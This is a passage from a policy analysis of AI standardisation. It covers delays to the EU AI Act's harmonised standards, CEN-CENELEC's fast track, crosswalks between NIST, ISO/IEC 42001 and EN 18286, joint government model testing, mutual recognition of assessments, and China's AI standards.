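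Adopting an international text surprisingly takes longer than writing a new one, though the difference almost disappears for standards with no legal role (2.7 years against 2.6). CEN and CENELEC blame the Commission's checks for the extra time. That is plausible for international texts, which were not written with EU law in mind. It explains less about European texts, where standards with a legal role take only half a year longer, and that may be because legislators ask for standards on harder subjects.

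CEN and CENELEC also say they account for around half of the total, but by their own figures their share is nearer 57 per cent for a European text and 64 per cent for an international one.

### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed both of the Commission's deadlines, according to *AI Act* (EPRS, 2025), a European Parliament research service briefing last updated in October 2026. The table lists the other main events.

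| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards by April 2025 |
| February 2025 | Its officials review all the drafts and find problems with their scope, level of detail and fit with one another |
| April 2025 | First deadline missed |
| June 2025 | New request, with a deadline at the end of August |
| August 2025 | Second deadline missed |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a fast track; the enquiry on EN 18286 opens |
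| May 2026 | Enquiries open on risk management, cybersecurity and logging |
| June 2026 | EN 18286 passes its final vote |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |

The first deadline gave the committee 23 months to write standards on ten subjects for a law that was still changing. The average for drafting alone was 37 months. CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, the quality management standard, just over three years after the request, which is almost exactly their average. So the committee was badly late by the Commission's calendar and about normal by its own. (The remaining standards have since overshot the average too.)

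Only two months before the first deadline, the Commission's review showed that the drafts did not fit together, which left little time to fix them. The Commission was quicker once the committee had finished EN 18286, citing it four months after the final vote.

### The fast track

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request, ETUC reports. The boards accepted that some of these projects met a market need, but the projects must wait until the responsible working group has dealt with the comments from the enquiry on the requested standards.

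Two weeks later the boards went further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small group of already active experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally write the text, would receive these drafts for information and final comments. The boards also agreed that a draft could skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry vote was positive.

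CEN's ordinary rules already allow a standard to skip the final vote when the committee accepts no technical changes after the enquiry. Under the fast track, JTC 21 leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it is to begin immediately after publication. Suppose an equality body points out that a test for bias ignores age. Normally the working group could add age and send the revised text to a final vote. On the fast track, the first edition would still leave out age, and if the Commission cited it anyway, companies could rely on it until the second edition.

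CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members warned of "serious unintended consequences", and that drafters thought the streamlined process was likely to seriously harm standardisation. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. According to CMS, the affected drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The committee has found these subjects the hardest to agree on. A small group can write a clause on bias quickly partly because fewer people are there to object, and outsiders already dispute whose interests the committee's experts represent.

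The record at iTeh Standards shows that EN 18286 still went to a final vote, so it did not use the shortcut. That vote closed 20 weeks after the enquiry, so the shortcut could have saved roughly 20 weeks at most, about an eighth of the time since the request. The small drafting group may save more time, but critics have better reason to worry about it, because national bodies can vote a draft down in the enquiry but can't easily rewrite it.

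The enquiries that opened in May 2026 could be the first real test. The Finnish standards body took comments on the risk management draft until 9 July (SFS, 2026), while the German edition was open for comment until 11 November. On 21 October, EPRS still listed every requested standard except EN 18286 as under development. No enquiry results appear to have been announced by early December.

When the enquiries opened, iTeh Standards listed publication dates of 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard. CEN and CENELEC had promised the full set by the end of 2026. If the May date holds, the company that sells the applicant-ranking software would get the logging standard about six months before its legal duties begin. The standards on datasets and bias were further behind.

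### How the law came to wait

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems such as hiring software, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved the first date to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and the second to 2 August 2028.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives two causes for the delay. Standards were late, and member states were slow to set up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment. Writing the standards faster might therefore not have been enough to keep the original date.

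The Act could have applied without standards, since they are voluntary, but each company would have had to defend its own reading of the Act to an authority that might not yet exist. The postponement spared companies this, but the Official Journal published it only on 24 July, nine days before the duties would have begun. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid for the work, and job applicants lost 16 months of protection.

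The delay also sets an awkward precedent, because many of the people drafting the standards work for companies that will have to follow them, and those companies now know that unfinished standards can postpone the law. There is no evidence that anyone slowed the work on purpose, and the shortage of experts explains much of the delay. Still, legislators who want standards on time would do better not to make the law's starting date depend on them.

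### The proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation to replace the one from 2012. It expects the changes to cut the average from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine it. The measures that bear most on speed are these:

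- clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests, with common specifications, which the Commission writes itself, as a fallback
- interim documents that companies could use to support conformity while the full standard is unfinished
- wider use, under certain conditions, of technical specifications from outside the European system
- a role for other standards organisations where the need is urgent or highly specialised

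The four-year target is ambitious. If drafting still takes 3.1 years, only 0.9 remain for the request and the citation, which together took 2.9 in 2024. For texts based on ISO or IEC work, drafting alone takes longer than four years. The Commission has begun to speed up its part, and its average citation time fell from 0.9 years to 0.7 in 2026. But to meet the target, it would have to cut the time its steps take by about two-thirds, unless the committees also draft faster.

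Deadlines alone are unlikely to get standards written fast enough, since the AI standards had two and were still late. Interim documents look more promising. The ranking company could have used a provisional text on logging in 2026, even if JTC 21 later changed it. Specifications that other bodies have already written might also help, such as IEEE's levels of transparency.

CEN and CENELEC support the aim of faster standards but oppose what they call parallel routes. In *Shaping the Future of European Standardization*, they ask legislators to address the "actual sources of delay", largely meaning the Commission's requests, assessments and citations. They want outside specifications to enter through a hub they run, and they have approved a quicker document type of their own, the European Agile Specification. A rival organisation would threaten their position, so their objection is to be expected.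 But they have a point about coherence, because the AI risk management draft already refers to another draft by an outdated title, even with a single committee in charge.

In a press release, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three associations of small firms welcome the chance to cite technical specifications, which could give small companies a presumption of conformity sooner. But they also warn that new organisations and common specifications could fragment the system. A small firm that can barely afford to send an expert to one committee will not be able to send experts to three. The associations also worry that making standards free to read will use up money that now pays for their experts. In December they called again for stronger representation, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

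OpenForum Europe, which speaks for open-source software, welcomed the proposal most warmly. Adach, writing for the group, argues that the 2012 regulation has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, especially software, and that open-source communities stand to gain significantly from easier access. Many of these communities already develop specifications in public and revise them often, so the present system suits them badly.

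### What each remedy gives up

The speed of AI development matters much less for some clauses than for others. A requirement to keep logs for at least six months will still make sense in ten years, but a test of how easily a language model can be tricked may be useless in one. This suggests writing short, stable requirements, with annexes that a committee can update. For the ranking software, the main text could require the provider to test every release by a method in the annex and keep the results. The annex would specify the number of applications and the file formats. But the Official Journal cites a particular edition, such as EN 18286:2026, so a new binding annex would need a new citation before it brought any presumption of conformity. An advisory annex can change quickly, but companies may ignore it. Drafters therefore have to accept either slower updates or weaker requirements, and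 the first edition still takes as long to write as before.

Governments can also write the first draft, as NIST does in its Zero Drafts pilot, so that the committee starts with a serious text. But NIST needed 16 months to produce one full draft, which means much of the work just happens earlier. Other countries also give up the choice of starting point. They can vote against the American wording, but they will be arguing about it from the first meeting.

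Codes of practice are the fastest option that has produced a complete text. The experts who wrote the EU's code for general-purpose models had nine months. However, codes skip the national vote and don't give companies a presumption of conformity. A code meant as a stopgap can also become permanent. According to EPRS, the Commission had still not requested standards for these models by October 2026 and pointed companies to the code instead.

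Common specifications would keep the presumption of conformity without requiring consensus. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, counts ten EU product laws that already provide for them and a proposal to add 16 more. It objects that nobody has explained who would draft them, whom the drafters would consult, or whether the Commission must try for a harmonised standard first. The Commission could presumably answer these questions in a page or two, but each safeguard it added would reduce the time saved.

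Copyright is the harder problem. After the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on access to harmonised standards, the supply of harmonised standards based on ISO and IEC texts stopped, and the two organisations and the Commission went to court. JTC 21 has avoided most of this by writing its own standards, although its logging draft depends on ISO/IEC 24970. A common specification would raise the same dispute if it reproduced ISO or IEC clauses. Leaving them out might give European companies their rules sooner, but those rules would differ from the ones their customers abroad already use.

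## Whether one assessment can serve several jurisdictions

A company that sells in several countries would like to assess its product once and use the result everywhere. How close it can get depends on what the countries share. Two governments may share only terminology, or one may let an assessor in the other country decide whether a product can enter its market.

| What the countries share | Tool | What the applicant-ranking company no longer has to do |
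|---|---|---|
| Terms | A common text, such as the ISO/IEC 22989 glossary | Describe its software in several vocabularies |
| Mapped requirements | A crosswalk, which matches the clauses of one document to those of another | Write new procedures where its old ones suffice |
| Comparable test results | A common test method and competent laboratories | Repeat the tests |
| Legal acceptance | An agreement between governments, or a rule in one country's law | Go through a second assessment |

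*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. It reports that companies are unsure which rules to follow and whom to hire to check their work. Rule-makers can write a new text, which can improve on the old ones but adds to the confusion, or copy an existing one, which keeps things simple but entrenches the original. Google, whose charitable arm paid for the report, would gain from fewer differences between countries.

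### International texts in European editions

European and international standards bodies share texts under two long-standing agreements. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 governs cooperation between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement does the same for IEC and CENELEC (KAN, *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations*). Both are meant to prevent duplicate work, according to SESEC's *Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements*.

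CENELEC's *European Standards (EN IEC)* describes how IEC standards for electrical products become European ones. When IEC sends out a draft for comment and a vote, CENELEC opens its own enquiry on the same text, and any final votes also run at the same time. If IEC's members approve a standard and CENELEC's do not, CENELEC can leave it out of the European collection or add European changes. According to CEN-CENELEC, 80 per cent of CENELEC's standards are identical to IEC publications or based on them.

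AI standards do not follow this route because SC 42 belongs to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, and CEN-CENELEC (2023) list JTC 1's work as permanently exempt from parallel development. CENELEC's technical board has to start each adoption separately. Bisconti and Galisai credit the Vienna Agreement with keeping European and global standards aligned, but the agreement works much less automatically for AI than they suggest.

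The separate start is probably one reason the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 appeared only in 2026, more than two years after the original. BSI (2026) says the two editions have no technical differences, so rewriting did not cause the delay.

EN ISO/IEC 42001, the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, has no more legal effect than the original. The Estonian standards body EVS (2026) names the AI Act in its catalogue entry for EN 18286 but no EU law in its entry for EN ISO/IEC 42001.

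JTC 21 uses international texts in supporting roles. CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft of EN 18286 lists two that are on their way to becoming European standards, one on logging and one on evaluating systems that process language. The committee wrote its own standards for quality and risk management, partly because the European Commission had ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act use different concepts of risk.

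Another reason is that the two standards cover different things. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, explain that ISO/IEC 42001 is used to assess whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, while EN 18286 is used to assess whether each of a defined set of AI systems will comply with the Act throughout its life. Suppose the ranking company also sells a spelling checker. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could cover both products through one set of company procedures. Under EN 18286, the company needs separate evidence for the ranking software, and good procedures for the spelling checker don't count as part of it.

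The rest of the world could not easily adopt EN 18286 instead. Naderi and his co-authors, who work for BSI, estimate that a provider with no high-risk systems could apply about 47 per cent of the clauses as they stand. Another 37 per cent would need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16 per cent would lose their meaning. A Canadian company that never sells in the EU would presumably have similar trouble.

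### Post-market monitoring in three documents

Where countries keep separate texts, a crosswalk shows how much of the work overlaps. NIST has published several for its AI Risk Management Framework, including one with Singapore in 2023 and one with Japan in 2024. A good crosswalk also shows which of two matched requirements is broader, since a company that meets the broader one also meets the narrower one, but not vice versa.

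The crosswalk below covers post-market monitoring, which is how a provider looks for problems after releasing a system. It uses version 1.0 of NIST's framework and the enquiry draft of EN 18286, whose clause numbers differ from those in the final standard.

| Part of the requirement | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (draft) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the system in use | Measure 2.4, Manage 4.1: monitor its behaviour and carry out a monitoring plan | Control A.6.2.6: monitor the system and its performance, if the company selects this control | 9.4.1: monitor every system covered until it is no longer in use | Partial: only the European duty is unconditional |
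| Listen to people outside the company | Measure 3.3: let users and affected communities report problems | Control A.8.3: let outsiders report adverse impacts | 9.4.3, 9.4.4: collect feedback and complaints, including from affected people | Close |
| Check that the system still meets the law | Govern 1.1: understand and manage legal requirements | 9.1: evaluate the management system | 9.4.1: evaluate the continuing compliance of each system | Weak |
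| Correct faults | Manage 4.3: track errors, respond and recover | 10.2: correct the fault and deal with its cause | 9.6: much the same | Close |
| Report serious incidents | Manage 4.3: inform affected communities and others concerned | Control A.8.4: plan how to inform users | 9.5: inform the authorities within two, 10 or 15 days | Partial: different recipients, and only the European text sets deadlines |

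Published crosswalks can miss requirements that two standards share. The draft's comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 lists no counterpart for clause 9, but according to a note in that clause, 9.6.2, on documenting faults, is identical to part of the international standard. Naderi and his co-authors list only "organizational performance evaluation" for ISO/IEC 42001 in this area, which leaves out control A.6.2.6. A certified company that relied on either comparison might rewrite procedures it could have kept.

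Suppose the ranking company measures every quarter how often its software wrongly rejects qualified applicants in each age group. The crosswalk lets it use the same figures under all three documents, but it still has to make the legal judgement and any report separately. If the rate for older applicants jumps from 8 to 20 per cent, under NIST's framework the company would record the change and decide what to do. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that it followed its own plan. Under EN 18286, it also has to work out whether the software still complies with the Act. If the software has breached people's fundamental rights, the company has at most 15 days to tell the authorities.

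Somebody also has to keep the table up to date. NIST is revising its framework, and if even one subcategory is renumbered, readers can end up at the wrong requirement.

### One questionnaire for the G7

Governments can also ask companies the same questions from the start. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of their Hiroshima Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. A developer answers one questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security, incident management and labelling of AI content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

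The OECD analysed the first 20 reports that September, which came from organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Few organisations apart from some of these large firms used watermarks or other technical means of showing where content came from.

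A shared questionnaire makes gaps easier to spot, but companies answer it in their own words, and no outside auditor has to confirm what they write. Two developers may both say that they test their models with outside experts, when one hired a dozen people for three months and the other hired two for an afternoon. A regulator could use the reports to decide what to ask next, but they could hardly replace its own assessment.

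### AI Verify

Singapore has gone further than most governments in turning principles into software that anyone can run. It introduced AI Verify as a pilot in 2022, released the code freely in 2023 and set up a foundation to develop it. The testing framework's 11 principles, which include transparency, safety, fairness and accountability, appear in many international guidelines.

A company using AI Verify answers questions about its processes and gives evidence for its answers. For some principles, it also runs technical tests. The original toolkit tested fairness, robustness and explainability in supervised models, such as those for credit scoring. Project Moonshot, a separate tool for language models, followed in 2024. The company can run everything on its own computers, so it does not have to send its model or data to the government. It gets a report, which it may share with customers.

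A fairness test might show that the ranking software wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified older applicants and 5 per cent of younger ones. AI Verify deliberately sets no ethical standard and does not guarantee that a tested system is free of bias, so the report has no pass mark, which makes it easier to use abroad. A German authority that rejects Singapore's view of fairness could still use the 20 per cent figure, as long as it trusted the test data and knew which version of the software the company had tested.

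The crosswalk between Singapore's AI Verify and NIST's framework shows a company which of its AI Verify answers also address NIST's outcomes, but it does not require an American agency or customer to accept those answers.

In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested real applications, which are harder to compare than models because each has its own users, data and safeguards. A hospital and a bank can rightly choose different tests for chatbots built on the same model.

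### When government institutes test the same model

The best evidence on whether one country's results can be used in another comes from a network of government AI institutes launched in November 2024. It took its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025. Institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore began with a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a given text.

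Singapore led a larger exercise with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts on topics such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. People and a language model then judged the answers.

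The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, so a test in English is poor evidence about safety in Telugu. The teams' testing methods also affected the results. A literal translation could lose what made the original prompt harmful. The language model that marked the answers did not always agree with human reviewers, and its reliability varied. The participants concluded that they needed translations suited to each culture, more thorough checks of the marking model's instructions, and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

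These problems arose even among institutes that were cooperating, had agreed on the models and harms in advance, and had nothing to gain from a particular result. Commercial laboratories with paying clients would probably differ more. A third exercise, on AI agents, focused on how to run the tests rather than on how the models performed, because methods for testing agents were so new.

Older industries deal with this through proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure identical samples and compare their results. A similar test for hiring software would be easy to organise. Ten laboratories could each receive the same version of the software and the same 2,000 applications, and report the error rate for each age group. If their rates for older applicants all fell between 19 and 21 per cent, authorities could reasonably rely on any of the laboratories. But if the rates ranged from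 8 to 30 per cent, it would be too early for countries to agree to accept one another's results, however similar their laws were.

### Trade rules and the recognition of assessors

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages governments to accept international standards. It also requires members to accept the results of other members' assessment procedures "whenever possible", even if those procedures differ from their own. But each government decides whether a foreign procedure gives it equivalent assurance, and it may first want to discuss whether the foreign assessors are competent. Exporters can therefore use the rule to argue for acceptance, but they have no automatic right to it.

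The agreement also covers goods but not services. The EU regulates AI systems as products, which fits the agreement well if the system is part of a machine. It is less clear whether the agreement applies when an employer in Toronto pays a monthly fee to use ranking software on a server in Dublin, since that could count as a service.

Accreditation bodies evaluate each other's work under a worldwide arrangement, now run by Global ACI, and those that pass treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A buyer in Brazil can therefore have some confidence in a certifier that a Japanese body has accredited. The arrangement covers each type of assessment separately, so the buyer should check that it includes AI management systems and that the Japanese body has joined for that purpose.

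This helps with voluntary certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, but governments and customers may still insist on accreditation from their own country, as BSI's three accreditations for that standard suggest. Accreditation alone also cannot make a foreign certifier a notified body under EU law. After Britain left the EU, BSI had to use its Dutch company to certify medical devices for the EU market.

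Governments can remove that obstacle with a mutual recognition agreement, which usually changes who may check a product but leaves the rules it must meet unchanged. If such an agreement covered AI, a Canadian body could examine a face recognition system against the EU's requirements, and the EU would accept its certificate. The preamble to the AI Act supports accepting foreign assessments in this way, citing the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization (European Commission's *Recital 127*). The foreign body must meet the Act's requirements for assessors, and the EU must have concluded an agreement with its country (DATUREX's *Recital 127*). Under the preamble, the Commission should also actively pursue such agreements.

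No agreement covering assessments under the AI Act appears to have been announced by early December 2026. Some digital trade agreements mention AI, but their commitments are much weaker. In one signed in 2020, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore undertook only to try to promote frameworks for responsible AI.

The missing agreement hardly matters for the ranking software, because its provider may assess it without outside help. A Canadian company can assess the software in Toronto against the EU's requirements and sell it in Germany, as long as it appoints a representative in the EU. An agreement would help mainly with systems that need an outside assessor, such as some biometric products and AI in medical devices.

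In 2021, Finland agreed to recognise Singapore's cybersecurity labels for smart devices. Germany did the same in 2022, and Singapore recognises both countries' labels. The schemes draw on the same European standard for consumer devices, and the German agreement specifies which level of Singapore's label corresponds to the German one. A camera maker can therefore use one assessment in both Singapore and Germany. AI has no comparable arrangement yet, because a common standard for hiring software, for example, would first have to specify what to test.

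Recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to safety. In May 2021 the EU stopped recognising Swiss assessments of new medical devices because it had not updated its agreement with Switzerland after wider political negotiations failed. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU.

### China

China takes part in the same international standards work as Europe. SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing, and China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a national standard, GB/T 45081. A company could therefore use one management system to meet the same standard in China and Europe. But China's rules on generative AI are much harder to reconcile with those elsewhere.

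China's standardisation law, revised in 2017, allows both mandatory and recommended national standards. Mandatory ones, marked GB, may cover health, safety, national security, the environment and basic needs of economic and social management. The responsible ministry proposes the standard, organises the drafting and consults the public, while the national standards administration approves the project and numbers the standard. The State Council, China's cabinet, then issues the standard or authorises another body to do so.

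Recommended standards, marked GB/T, normally come from technical committees that the standards administration oversees. Companies may ignore them unless a law, a contract or a regulator requires them.

China's mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438, took effect in September 2025. It requires labels that people can see or hear, as well as hidden labels in a file's data that identify the content as AI-generated and name the provider. The letters on an image must be at least 5 per cent of the length of its shorter side in height. The EU's AI Act also requires machine-readable marks, and one piece of software could write both sets of data into a file. But a company that complies only with the EU's rule for providers could lack the visible label that China requires.

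Another standard, GB/T 45654, covers the security of generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. It is only recommended, but it builds on a 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee that providers used when registering public chatbots with the authorities. Many such services must register, so the document had more force than a recommendation.

The 2024 document is also far more specific than most texts on AI risk. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must draw at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. ISO/IEC 42001 and the European drafts leave such limits to the company, so the Chinese limits would be much easier for an auditor to check.

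The difficulty is agreeing on what counts as an acceptable answer. The document lists 31 risks, including discrimination by age or sex, which European law also prohibits in many settings. Other risks are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image. Suppose the ranking company launches a public chatbot that gives career advice. Laboratories in China and Germany could share test questions about age discrimination and compare the results. But if a jobseeker asks it about workers' protests, an answer that a German user would find helpful might fail the Chinese test. More precise measurement would not help, because the two governments want different answers.

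China's case therefore shows why different kinds of sharing should be considered separately. China and Europe already share management standards, and they could come to share some technical tests. But a company should not expect either side to accept the other's overall assessment of a chatbot.

### Lower costs or lower protection

The financial case for convergence is strong, but most of the savings may not require one country to accept another's compliance decision. Suppose the ranking company sells in three countries and each assessment costs €30,000, made up of €10,000 for documentation, €10,000 for tests, and €10,000 for deciding whether the results show that the product complies with local law. Three separate assessments cost €90,000. If all three countries accept the same documents and test results, the total falls to €50,000. If two of them also accept the third country's decision,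 it falls to €30,000. In this invented case, two-thirds of the possible saving comes from sharing documents and test results, which still lets each country make its own decision.

Critics of convergence fear that countries will agree on whatever the least demanding of them can accept. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that the fear is reasonable. If the EU had accepted that standard for the AI Act, companies would have saved money, but they could have claimed a presumption of conformity without meeting the European duties on monitoring and reporting incidents. If countries recognise each other's assessments, a company can also look for the most lenient assessor in any of them and use one bad certificate to sell in them all.

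Convergence can also strengthen protection. A small country may have a strict law against discrimination but nobody able to test hiring software. With a shared test and access to a laboratory abroad, its regulator could enforce the law, which companies now find easy to ignore. Faveri and colleagues add that overlapping rules make it harder for multinational companies to seek out the weakest regulator. That is true if the shared rules are demanding, but weak shared rules would let companies meet a low standard everywhere.

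The argument is therefore much stronger for terms, documents and test methods than for limits. Germany and Singapore can measure wrongful rejections in the same way and still decide separately whether 8 per cent is too many. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* sets out a plan for the public sector that follows a similar order. Governments would spend the first years on common definitions, pilot projects and ways to verify claims, and integrate their systems across borders only in years four and five.

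Face recognition would be a sensible first subject for an agreement on AI assessments, because laboratories largely agree on how to count false matches and the EU requires an outside assessor in some cases. Governments could accept a foreign laboratory's error rates and still decide for themselves whether their police may use the system.
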